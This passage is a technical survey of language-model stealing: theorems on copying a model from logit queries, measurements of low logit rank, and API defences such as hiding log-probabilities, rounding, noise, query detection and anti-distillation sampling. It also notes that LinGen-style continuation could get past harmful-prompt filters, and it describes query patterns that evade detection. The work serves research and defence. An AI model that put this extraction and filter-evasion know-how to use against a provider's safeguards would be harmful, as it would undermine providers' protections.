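The researchers tested LinGen on OLMo-1b with 40,000 histories, 10,000 futures and 50 target prompts from Wikipedia. They generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each target. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among all the histories and among all the futures, so that LinGen had only nonsense to work with. The table gives the KL divergence from OLMo-1b's own predictions, added up over the 15 tokens:

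| Method | Ordinary histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| OLMo-1b at the end of its first training stage | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| LinGen with coefficients fitted to the first token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The third row tests whether low rank in the next-token logits would have been enough. With coefficients fitted only to the first token, the procedure predicted that token well but soon went wrong. It worked better when the coefficients were fitted to match the target on many futures.

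The comparison with the earlier checkpoint is impressive because that checkpoint had already trained on about four trillion tokens. The samples are mostly readable. Given the start of an article about a radio station in Oklahoma, LinGen with ordinary histories named the station's owner and another station whose broadcasts it carries. With shuffled histories, one continuation called the station "a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

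LinGen is still far from an accurate copy by the standard of the stealing theorems. Liu and Moitra used Pinsker's inequality to turn KL divergence into total variation distance, but for a divergence of 2.85 it gives a bound greater than 1, which is useless because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. LinGen also has to query the original model 40,000 times for each new token, or 600,000 times for a 15-token continuation. Because it uses 40,000 histories, its success does not show that a small basis exists.

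In these experiments, step 1 also required the logits for the target prompt followed by each future, so the model received the target before LinGen started writing. Golowich and colleagues expect that another model could supply the coefficients, since different models share many relations, but they did not test this. If it works, filtering individual prompts for harmful requests may not be a sufficient safeguard. Mehrotra and colleagues list whether coefficients can be transferred from open models to the most advanced ones as an open question.

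### Input-switched affine networks

A model with exactly low logit rank has a simple description, which Golowich and colleagues call a time-varying input-switched affine network, or ISAN. It stores a vector x of d numbers as its hidden state. At each position t it does two things:

- It draws the next token z from softmax(Bₜ x), where the matrix Bₜ has one row per token.
- It replaces x with A(z, t) · x, where A(z, t) is a d-by-d matrix that depends on the token and the position.

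*Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduced the original version, whose matrices do not depend on the position, as a neural network that would be easier to interpret. The paper acknowledges discussions with Herbert Jaeger about observable operator models, which also apply one matrix per symbol. The main difference is that Jaeger's models compute probabilities as a linear function of the state, whereas an ISAN computes logits that way and then applies a softmax.

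Noisy parity shows how compact an ISAN can be. The state can be a single number, x, that starts at 1. A 1 at a secret position multiplies x by −1, and every other token leaves it unchanged. While the model writes the random bits, Bₜ is zero, so both tokens have probability ½. At the end, for a noise rate of 0.25, the logits of 0 and 1 are 0.549x and −0.549x. If x = 1, the model writes 0 with probability 0.75, and if x = −1, it writes 1 with probability 0.75.

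Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has an exact description as an ISAN with d hidden numbers if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most d at every history length. The proof that an ISAN has rank at most d is short. If the state after a history h is x(h), then reading a future of k tokens multiplies it by k matrices, and B multiplies the result. Mean-centring is also linear, so for each future the logits are a fixed matrix times x(h). The extended matrix is therefore the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d.

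The proof of the other direction reuses Kakade and colleagues' construction, with rows of logits instead of probabilities. The state is the list of coefficients on at most d basis histories, A(z, t) updates it when the model outputs z, and B contains the basis histories' next-token logits. With logits, the update doesn't need to divide by the probability of z, because the row of h already contains the logits after hz.

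The proof depends on mean-centred logits. A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, and this second term is not linear in the state. In the attack on the last layer, the term added at most one dimension, because it is the same for every next token. In the extended matrix it varies with both the history and the future, so it could add many dimensions.

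Like Kakade and colleagues' operators, the matrices A(z, t) can be enormous. With 100,000 tokens and 500 hidden numbers, they together have 25 billion entries for each position. The 2016 paper noted that very large vocabularies might require additional techniques.

A logit rank of 1 is enough to express noisy parity, which is conjectured to be hard to learn efficiently from random samples. If that conjecture is right, learning all models of low logit rank efficiently requires queries.

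## December 2025 to 2026: copying a model from its logits

In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues proved that a learner can copy any model of approximately low logit rank with a polynomial number of logit queries. They believe this is the first complete learning guarantee for a class of distributions that plausibly includes modern language models. However, the theorem requires the logit matrix to be much closer to low rank than it was in their measurements.

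### A low-rank matrix that fits on average

No real model has exactly low logit rank, so the theorem needs a definition of "approximately". The definition uses a sequence that joins the beginning of a text the model wrote, one token picked uniformly at random, and a piece from the middle of a second, independent text, starting at the next position. The model has ε-approximate logit rank d if, for each place where the first piece can end, some matrix of rank d predicts the mean-centred logit of a random next token after this sequence with an average error of at most ε, wherever the second piece ends.

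Because this error is an average, the model can break the pattern badly on rare texts. An average error of 0.01 allows an error of 10 on one text in a thousand.

Let T be the length of the texts and V the size of the vocabulary. For a tolerance η, the learner's output is, with high probability, a distribution within total variation distance η of the original. The learner can then sample from this distribution without making any more queries. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of logit queries is at most on the order of

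T¹³ · d⁴ · V⁴ / η⁴,

provided that ε is at most about

η⁹ / (T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴).

As with Liu and Moitra's theorem, exhaustive search takes fewer queries than the bound when texts are short. For a model of rank 2 that writes 100 bits, with η = 0.01, the bound is about 3 × 10³⁶ queries, but there are only about 10³⁰ histories. At 200 bits, the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁰ queries, well below the roughly 10⁶⁰ histories.

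Each query has to return the logits of the whole vocabulary. Even mean-centring a single logit requires the log-probabilities of all the tokens, because the average includes the rarest ones. An API that shows only the top 20 tokens does not provide them. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, used a small Qwen model trained on mathematics problems to measure how much probability such an API would hide. The tokens outside the top 20 had a total probability of 17.6% on average. The learner would know this total, but not how the model divides it among more than 150,000 tokens.

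### Futures that a sample misses

The learner can store logits for only a limited number of test futures. Liu and Moitra's learner draws test futures at random from the model's predictions. This works for probabilities because a future that is improbable after every basis history stays improbable in any combination of their probabilities with moderate coefficients. When logits are combined instead, such a future can become probable.

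Golowich and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of logits, (M, 0) and (M, M/2), where M is large. If M is 60, the second token has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ in the first case and 10⁻¹³ in the second. In a billion samples from either distribution, the learner would almost certainly see only the first token, so the two would look identical. But if a combination divides the logits by 60, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the second token's probability is 27% in the first case and 38% in the second.

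The combination doesn't need such a small coefficient. Subtracting the logits of another history, say (59, 0), gives (1, 0) and (1, 30). The first token is now the more likely one in the first case and almost impossible in the second.

A single logit query would distinguish these two examples, because it returns both logits. The problem returns for longer futures, because there are too many to query and the important ones may be too improbable to appear in a sample. The learner also can't choose test futures in advance to cover every possible combination. The new algorithm therefore adds test futures as it runs, whenever a combination it uses turns out to be wrong.

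### Solving for every coefficient at once

The other obstacle is that coefficients can grow as the text gets longer. A learner could work out in advance how to write each one-token extension of a basis history in terms of the next basis, then update its coefficients after every token. With 500 basis histories and coefficients between −1 and 1, each new coefficient is a sum of 500 products, so the bound on its size grows by a factor of 500 with every token and reaches about 10²⁷ after ten. Measurement errors could grow just as fast.

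Liu and Moitra prevent this by projecting the estimate onto a set of distributions with small coefficients after each token, using KL divergence. This projection is a convex problem when the coefficients combine probabilities, but not when they combine logits. For example, if two tokens have logits (c, 0), the KL divergence from their distribution to a fair coin is 0 at c = 0, 0.60 at c = 4 and 0.69 at c = 8. If the divergence were convex in c, its value at c = 4 would be at most 0.345, the average of its values at 0 and 8. Without convexity, a standard optimisation method can get stuck at a point that is not optimal.

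Golowich and colleagues remark that other distances cause similar trouble. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is an exception, because it is convex in the coefficients. But any distance also depends on exponentially many futures, and the learner has measured only a few of them.

The new algorithm avoids distances between distributions altogether. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_t be the text so far, and let c(s, i) be the coefficient of the i-th basis history of length s in the description of the first s tokens. Write L(s, i, f) for the measured mean-centred logit of the last token of f, when f follows that basis history. For every length s below t and every test future f at length s + 1, the learner requires

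Σᵢ c(s, i) · L(s, i, x_{s+1} f) = Σⱼ c(s+1, j) · L(s+1, j, f),

with all coefficients between −2 and 2. At length 0 the only history is the empty one, and its coefficient is 1.

Both sides of the equation predict the same logit. On the left, the learner treats x_{s+1} as the first token of the future, and on the right as the last token of the history. The equations and limits are linear in the unknown coefficients, so they form a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

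The equations almost always have a solution. The basis histories form a barycentric spanner of a large sample, so for nearly every text the model writes, coefficients of at most 2 reproduce the measured logits of each prefix. With these coefficients, both sides of each equation equal the measured logit for the same complete text, so all the equations hold at once.

To generate the next token, the copy combines the basis histories' next-token logits, using the coefficients for length t, and applies softmax. It then adds the new token and solves a slightly larger program, recomputing the coefficients for all earlier prefixes as well. Fixing the coefficients one token at a time could fail, because coefficients that satisfy the current equations might leave no small solution for the next ones.

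### Letting wrong predictions choose the tests

The complete algorithm has five steps:

1. For each length, start with one test future from a sampled text.
2. Sample many histories of each length and query their logits on the tests. Also query each possible next token followed by the tests for the next length, since the equations use these values. Pick basis histories whose combinations, with coefficients of at most 2, describe all the sampled ones.
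3. Sample new texts from the model. For every prefix of each text, solve the linear program, as if the copy were writing that text.
4. Check whether the two sides of the equations also agree on futures outside the list. These futures consist of the tokens that come next in the sampled text, up to some later position, followed by any possible token.
5. If the two sides differ by more than a threshold, add that future to the tests for that length and return to step 2. If every check passes, store the basis histories' logits and stop.

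In noisy parity, for example, a model writes three fair coin flips as bits and then the parity of the first and third, which it gets wrong 25% of the time. After the first three bits, the logit of 0 is 0.549 if the correct parity is 0 and −0.549 if it is 1. At all earlier positions, the logit of 0 is 0.

If the only test at each length is the next token 0, the tests at lengths one and two have a logit of 0 after every history, so the equations at these lengths hold for any coefficients. The solver might then set every coefficient to zero, and the copy would predict the last bit no better than chance.

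The learner then samples a text that begins with 101. It checks the equation at length one on a new future, the tokens 0 and 1 followed by 0. The left side is the true logit, 0.549, and the right side is 0, so the learner adds this future to the tests. The next round adds a similar future at length two. If the basis histories are 0, 00 and 000, the equations now require the coefficients for 1, 10 and 101 to be −1, −1 and 1. The copy therefore assigns a logit of 0.549 to 0 as the last bit, which gives the correct probability of 75%.

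With 100 coin flips, the learner would need at most 99 additions, one for each length from 1 to 99. The learner doesn't have to guess which positions are secret, because every sampled text continues to the noisy bit at the end.

The same idea works for sums of several parities, with one hidden number for each parity. Golowich and colleagues use this to derive a weaker form of the Kushilevitz–Mansour theorem, a 1991 result about learning functions of many bits through queries.

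### How often a future can be a surprise

The algorithm stops because the learner's equations can fail only a limited number of times when the model has low logit rank. If the rank is exactly d, each history h has a list φ(h) of d numbers, each future f has a list ψ(f) of d numbers, and every logit is the inner product of the two. The gap between the two sides of an equation is then v · ψ(f), where the vector v depends on the coefficients but not on f.

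Without measurement errors, this gap is zero for every test on the list. If it is nonzero for a new future, ψ of that future can't be a linear combination of the vectors for the old tests. Each addition at a given length therefore adds a dimension, which can happen at most d times.

With small errors, this argument is too weak. The gap on the old tests is only close to zero in terms of the low-rank approximation, and a new vector might differ from the old ones by a tiny amount each time. The elliptical potential argument handles this by measuring a volume instead of counting dimensions. Let

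M = λI + Σ ψ(f)ψ(f)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the k tests on the list, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The determinant of M grows as the tests cover more directions, and adding a future with vector ψ multiplies it by 1 + ψᵀM⁻¹ψ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(v · ψ)² ≤ (vᵀMv) · (ψᵀM⁻¹ψ).

Suppose the gap is at most γ on each old test and v has length at most B. With λ = γ²/B², the factor vᵀMv is at most (k + 1)γ². If the gap on the new future is at least γ√(k + 1), then ψᵀM⁻¹ψ is at least 1, so the determinant at least doubles.

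But the determinant can't keep doubling for long. It starts at λᵈ, and if no ψ is longer than R, it never exceeds (λ + kR²/d)ᵈ. The number of additions therefore satisfies

k ≤ d · log₂(1 + kR²B²/(dγ²)).

This allows about 45 additions per dimension if RB/γ is a million, and only about 66 if it is a billion. The threshold in step 5 has to exceed γ, the limit on the gaps for the old tests, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of additions, and Golowich and colleagues set it that way. Their γ is much larger than the measurement error of a single logit, because each gap combines many measured logits.

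Once all the checks pass, the copy's errors add up slowly. Each equation adds at most about the threshold to the average error of the next-token logits, so the error after t tokens is at most about t times the threshold. An error of 0.01 in the logits changes the next-token distribution by at most 0.005 in total variation. Summing these changes over all T positions gives a final distance proportional to T² times the threshold.

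### Queries made of joined texts

The definition of approximate logit rank covers only texts that join two pieces of the model's ordinary output, so the proof has to show that the learner's queries are of this kind. Small deviations from the assumed class are easy to handle when a learner uses only random samples. If the true distribution is much closer than 1/n to one in the class, n samples are unlikely to reveal the difference. But a learner that makes queries may submit texts that the model would almost never write, and on those texts the logits could be far from any low-rank matrix.

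Liu and Moitra's algorithm can run into this problem. It builds some of its queries one token at a time, and at each step it may be more than twice as likely as the model to choose a certain token. Over 100 tokens, it could become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as the model to produce a certain text, so a guarantee that holds on average for the model's own texts would be worthless.

In the new algorithm, both the basis histories and the test futures come from texts sampled from the model. Every query consists of the beginning of one sampled text, one arbitrary token, and a piece of another sampled text from the positions that follow. The definition uses exactly this kind of text. The two sampled pieces might be unrelated, such as the beginning of a recipe and part of a court ruling, but each is something the model would plausibly write.

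This step is also the main reason the condition on ε is so strict. A small average error still allows a few large ones, and a large error in any query could make the learner's result wrong, so the proof requires accuracy on every pair of sampled texts. N texts give N² pairs, and N grows as d⁴ in the proof, so this step contributes a factor of d⁸ to the d^9.5 in the condition. A less conservative argument might reduce the exponent considerably.

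### The decay that the theorem needs

For texts of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 500 and η = 0.1, the condition requires an average logit error of at most about 10⁻⁹⁵. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is precise to about 16 digits, so rounding errors alone would exceed this limit.

Increasing the rank d makes the theorem's condition harder to meet if the error keeps following the measured power law. In the OLMo2-1b measurement, which followed the average-case definition, the error fell only as about d^−0.1, but the theorem requires it to fall faster than d^−9.5. Doubling the rank divides the measured error by about 1.07 and the permitted error by about 720.

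Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say their assumption matches the measurements up to the exponent. The measurements do support the form of the assumption. The error hardly changed when the researchers used matrices with half or a quarter as many entries, which suggests it would also be about the same for the full matrix. But the exponent determines whether the theorem applies to a real model, and at present the theorem does not apply.

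Mehrotra and colleagues mention the same limitation in their slides and add that unnamed parallel work relaxes the conditions. Golowich and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d. Even then, accurate copies would take a very large number of queries. At the measured decay, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The bound on queries grows with the fourth power of the rank, so each halving would multiply the bound by about a trillion.

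The algorithm may work better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. With a rank of 4,000 and the prompt "Once upon a time", the copy began a story about a baby bear and continued, "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The text is readable and mostly grammatical, but a few sentences are little evidence of how close the copy's distribution is to the original's. The rank is also large for such a small model. An ISAN of rank 4,000 would need a matrix with 16 million entries for each token, about twice the number of parameters in the original model.

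### Doing without logits

If an API returns only sampled text, the learner can estimate the logits from token frequencies, but rare tokens require many samples. If every mean-centred logit is at most λ in absolute value, every token has probability at least e^(−2λ)/V. Estimating all the logits after one history to within 0.01 then takes on the order of e^(2λ) · V · 10⁴ samples. For λ = 10 and V = 100,000, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ samples.

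If the API allowed it, a high sampling temperature would make the task much easier, because it divides all the logits by the same number. At a temperature of 60, the logits (60, 0) and (60, 30) become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and a few hundred samples would usually be enough to distinguish them. The learner must then multiply its estimates by 60, which also multiplies their errors, but the number of samples needed remains polynomial.

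Golowich and colleagues leave open whether ordinary conditional queries are enough to learn every model of low logit rank efficiently. They note that a sufficiently accurate algorithm for doing so would also solve what appears to be an open problem about learning the signs of sparse polynomials from queries.

### Checking that two models agree

Checking a copy takes far fewer queries than the theorem's bound for making one. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that about n/ε² logit queries are enough to estimate the total variation distance between two models to within ε, where n is the length of the texts. This number doesn't depend on the rank or the vocabulary size.

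The method samples texts x from one model, P, and computes the probability of each text under both P and the other model, Q. It then averages

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

The expected value of this quantity is the total variation distance. For example, let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Heads contributes 0, because Q gives it a higher probability than P does. Tails contributes 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The average is 0.4, the distance between the two coins.

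Each value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 texts are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Each text of 100 tokens takes at most 300 queries (100 to sample it and 100 to compute its probability under each of the two models), so the total is at most about 5.5 million queries.

An attacker could therefore train a copy by any method, including ordinary distillation, and then measure its distance from the original. If the distance is small, the copy meets the same standard as the theorems, even if nobody can prove that the training method works in general. If the distance is large, the copy has failed, and the measurement doesn't show how to improve it.

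No method can use substantially fewer queries in the worst case. Price and colleagues prove this with pairs of models that first output a random label and then follow a secret path of nearly n bits that depends on the label. The two models differ on the last bit for only some of the labels. A tester has to follow the whole path to find out whether they differ, which takes about n queries per label. The distance between the models equals the fraction of labels for which they differ, and estimating it to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels.

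Real servers often return slightly different logits for the same text, for instance because they process it together with other users' requests. A model can therefore appear to differ from itself unless the tester averages repeated answers. If each probability has a relative error of σ, the number of queries rises to about (n + n²σ²)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For texts of n = 100 tokens, an error of 1% adds about 1% to the number of queries, while an error of 10% doubles it.

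With conditional queries alone, the bound is about n²K/ε², where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any position. If both models choose among 20 tokens at each step, comparing texts of 100 tokens to within 0.01 takes on the order of two billion queries. Price and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about nK/ε², so it is unknown whether the extra factor of n is necessary.

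## 2024 to 2026: what the theory implies for defending a deployed model

Providers can use the stealing theorems to identify API features that make a model easier to copy. They decide whether to return log-probabilities and how precisely, whether users can write the start of an answer, how many queries to allow, and which prompts to refuse.

The benefit of hiding log-probabilities depends on which matrix has low rank. If the probability matrix has low rank, Liu and Moitra's theorem shows that sampled text is enough to copy the model, so hiding log-probabilities only makes copying harder. If only the logit matrix has low rank, the known guarantee that the model can be copied requires the logits of the whole vocabulary. Hiding them removes this guarantee, but copying may still be possible, because nobody knows whether samples alone are enough.

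Current language models are in the second group at best, because their probability matrices have high rank. No one has proved whether an outsider can efficiently copy a model when its provider returns only text.

### Log-probabilities and temperature

A provider that hides log-probabilities should also limit the sampling temperature, because Golowich and colleagues show that samples at a high temperature can replace logit queries. Suppose a model's mean-centred logits go up to 20 in absolute value. At the normal temperature of 1, the bound on the number of samples per history contains the factor e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, which reduces the factor to e²⁰. The learner then has to double its estimates, which doubles their errors, so it needs four times as many samples to compensate. The combined factor is still only about 2 × 10⁹, and at a temperature of 20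 it is about 3,000. Even a modest temperature setting can therefore eliminate most of the extra samples a learner needs when it has no access to logits.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

The logit theorem requires a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the major commercial APIs provide much less. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without reasoning. According to OpenAI's API reference, the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user expects log-probability requests to be rejected with an error for most of the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.3. GPT-5.4 accepts both log-probability and temperature settings, but only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI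 has since released newer models, whose settings may differ.

Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. Google's own interface may offer more. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, which would leave users of Anthropic's API with only text.

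Sampling text from a reasoning model is also a poor substitute for a conditional query. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning reaches one of two conclusions with equal probability. After the first conclusion, each visible token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* otherwise. After the second, the probabilities are reversed. If a reply begins with *a*, the first conclusion has probability 0.9, so the next token is *a* with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose the user supplies the *a*, and the API generates new hidden reasoning that ignores it. Both conclusions are equally likely again, so the next token is *a* with probability 0.5. A learner that treats this reply as a conditional sample would learn the wrong distribution.

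Low logit rank may not hold for models with hidden reasoning either. The visible text follows an average of many distributions, one for each possible line of reasoning, and the logarithm of an average does not equal the average of the logarithms. Golowich and colleagues measured models without hidden reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about the visible answers of models that use it.

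### Letting users write the start of an answer

Some APIs have let users supply the first words of the model's reply, a feature called prefilling. Without it, a learner who wants to know what follows a certain opening has to wait until the model writes that opening. If the opening has 20 tokens and the model chooses each with probability 0.5, this happens about once in a million replies.

Noisy parity shows that prefilling and log-probabilities should be considered together. Suppose that a model answers every prompt with 100 coin flips and a noisy parity bit that is wrong 25% of the time. The table shows how hard it is to find the secret positions:

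| | Log-probabilities shown | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefilling allowed** | 100 queries | 7,400 queries |
| **No prefilling** | slightly more than 100 replies | no known polynomial algorithm |

Without prefilling, the learner can't choose the coin flips. But if the API reports the probability of each token it writes, the last token's probability is always either 0.75, which means the last bit is the correct parity, or 0.25, which means it is wrong. The learner can therefore remove all the noise and solve the resulting linear equations. The original hard problem returns only if the provider removes both prefilling and the reported probabilities.

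This example is a worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary language models become hard to copy in the same way. Users still choose the prompt, so the protection covers only what the model computes from its own reply.

### Rounding and noise

A provider that wants to keep returning log-probabilities can make them less precise. Golowich and colleagues prove that their theorem still holds when the logits contain small errors. For a model of exact logit rank 500, texts of 20 tokens and a final distance of 0.1 between the copy and the original, the permitted error is about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Rounding to two decimal places introduces much larger errors, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the attack works. But the proof is conservative, and an attack could still work with errors far above this limit.

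If the provider adds fresh random noise to every reply, an attacker can reduce it by repeating the query and averaging the results. Suppose the true log-probability is −1.37 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of n replies has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, so 10,000 replies reduce it to 0.001. Rounding to one decimal place instead gives −1.4 every time, so repeating the query never reveals the missing 0.03.

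Combining noise with rounding can be a weaker defense than rounding alone. If the provider adds the noise before rounding, some replies are −1.3, others −1.4 or −1.5, and their average again approaches the true value of −1.37.

Rounding logits to two decimal places would hardly hide a model's width, because an attacker can find a pattern across many numbers without knowing each one precisely. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.003. For 5,000 prompts and 10,000 tokens, a matrix of independent errors of this size has a largest singular value of about 0.5. By Weyl's inequality, adding it to the logits can't change any singular value by more than that. If the logits typically differ from their mean by 1 and spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each direction has a singular value of about 110.

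Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, look for noise that hides a model's width. They find that averaging about 40 replies weakens independent noise enough for the attack to work. Adding the same noise vector for every prompt is no better, because it adds at most one dimension. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 damages the text without hiding the width. Sorting random noise into the same order as the logits preserves the model's ranking of tokens, but that ranking alone reveals the width.

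Their solution computes the noise from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider applies a function that stretches the gaps between high logits, which helps keep the most likely tokens in the same order. With Gaussian noise, the defense resisted every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried.

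The method protects the width and, indirectly, the last layer, but it is not designed to stop someone from copying the output distribution. Liu and Moitra's learner even creates fixed noise by measuring each next-token distribution once and reusing the result. Their proof shows that the learner still works with small errors of this kind if the probability matrix has low rank.

Evidence from smaller systems also suggests that rounding is a weak defence. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) tests how much classifiers' outputs reveal about their adapters, small sets of weights added to a model in fine-tuning. Rounding the scores or showing only the highest ones made almost no difference. Returning only the label reduced the leak to chance level, but also reduced the service's measured utility by 0.167.

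### Query limits and suspicious prompts

The theorems give upper limits on what an attacker needs, so a provider can't use them to determine which quota is safe. Showing that a quota is safe would require a proof that every possible attack needs more queries than the quota allows. An attacker can also easily avoid a per-account quota by using more accounts.

Detecting unusual prompts seems more promising. Liu and Moitra's learner can submit texts that the model would almost never write, and the logit learner joins pieces of unrelated texts. A provider could refuse such prompts or answer them incorrectly with little effect on the distribution of the model's own texts. But customers also send texts that the model would never write, such as a contract followed by a question about a recipe, and they would notice wrong answers.

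An attack doesn't have to use strange prompts, either. The 7,400-query attack on noisy parity submits histories that are almost all zeros, which are easy to recognise. The learner can instead do the following:

1. Draw 100 random bits and submit them as a history.
2. Submit 100 variants of this history, each with a different bit flipped.
3. Repeat with new random bits, and count how often the reply to each variant agrees with the reply to the original.

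The two replies agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 if the flipped position is not secret, and 0.375 if it is. By Hoeffding's inequality, 295 rounds, or about 30,000 queries, are enough to classify all 100 positions correctly with 99% probability. Each history alone looks exactly like the model's own coin flips. To detect the attack, the provider would have to notice that many histories differ by a single bit, even if they come from different accounts.

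LinGen continues one prompt by querying the model with others. If someone got it to work without ever submitting the target prompt, filters for harmful content would face a related problem.

Some defences are designed to waste an attacker's queries instead of blocking them. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a system called Knowledge Trap, which gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and the amount of activity in the session. Once the score exceeds 0.6, the system briefly mentions an obscure topic in each answer. An attacker who bases new questions on earlier answers then asks about this topic and is led to other obscure topics. The information is true but has little value for training. The trap contains 1,500 such topics in each field.

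In tests with GPT-4.1 on medical, financial and legal questions, the trap reduced the agreement between the copy and the original by 6.2% on average. The effect is small, and the attacker can delay the trap by starting new sessions. With Dai and Dong's settings, a long query with the maximum keyword score of 1 starts at 0.50. If the system is set for an attacker who makes 1,000 queries, a session of such queries becomes suspicious only after 143 of them. The trap also depends on the attacker following the references, which the learners in the stealing theorems don't need to do.

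### Copying in practice

Companies that copy commercial models collect prompts and answers, then train a student model to give the teacher's answers a high probability. This doesn't require a rank theorem. The usual training loss is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) under the student. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, averaged over the prompts. A student that reduced this divergence to zero would reproduce the teacher's output distribution on those prompts. No theorem guarantees that training will achieve this, but a student can be useful long before it matches the teacher. It also starts with a general knowledge of language, unlike the learners in the theorems.

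In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
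| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools |

According to Anthropic, the exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges each. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

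These campaigns were far too small for the attacks in the theorems. Measuring even a concentrated next-token distribution to within 0.01 takes about 31,000 samples, so 16 million exchanges would cover only about 500 histories. The campaigns were large enough for distillation, which can work with far less data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers. A student model can be trained on such grades without copying the distribution of Claude's own answers, so this use falls outside the theory's definition of stealing.

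Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes how an attacker can train a separate model to invent plausible reasoning for each answer, then train the student model on that reasoning.

Anthropic responded with tighter checks on new accounts, systems to detect coordinated traffic, and information sharing with other companies. A bill on the same problem, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283), was introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a proposal.

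### Making the answers worse for training

Another approach is to change the answers so that student models learn less from them. Let P be the original output distribution and Q the altered one that the provider serves. If a copy is within η of Q in total variation distance, and Q is within δ of P, then the copy is within η + δ of P by the triangle inequality. So if the change is too small for customers to notice, a good copy of the altered model is almost as valuable as a copy of the original to a learner who only wants the output distribution. Against that learner, such a change can protect the model only if it makes Q harder to learn than P.

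Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, favours tokens that the provider expects to harm a student model trained on them. The provider estimates this harm using a stand-in student. Hartman and colleagues point out that the resulting reasoning often contains nonsense words, broken grammar and loops of repeated tokens. An attacker can therefore filter out damaged answers, ask again, or use a small model to flag them.

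Hartman and colleagues propose deleting whole sentences from the reasoning instead. Their method, TARS, looks for sentences that later parts of the reasoning attend to strongly, and first removes remarks about planning, doubt and self-checking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The calculations mostly remain and the final answer doesn't change, so the damage is harder to see. In their tests, student models trained on the edited reasoning performed worse. But TARS doesn't help an API that already hides the reasoning, and it doesn't stop a learner from copying the distribution of final answers.

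### Sharing randomness between accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave each customer's output distribution unchanged and instead make the answers to different accounts depend on each other. A model needs random numbers to draw its tokens, and a computer usually generates them from a starting number called a seed. The method, LADS, works out the seed for each request as follows:

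1. It assigns the prompt to a bucket of prompts with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many prompts from this account have fallen into the bucket so far.
3. It computes the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret key.

Each account's first question about fractions thus gets the same seed, and its second gets a new one. A customer with one account sees ordinary independent samples, but if 50 accounts send the same prompt once each, they all receive the same answer. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores the prompt, K accounts with T requests each yield only T different samples. The standard bound on the student's error then shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times larger.

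For language models, Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the teacher and wrote ten versions of each training prompt. Prompts in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7, to imitate errors in the sorting. The table gives the students' accuracy on two mathematics tests and a programming test:

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of the gain that remains |
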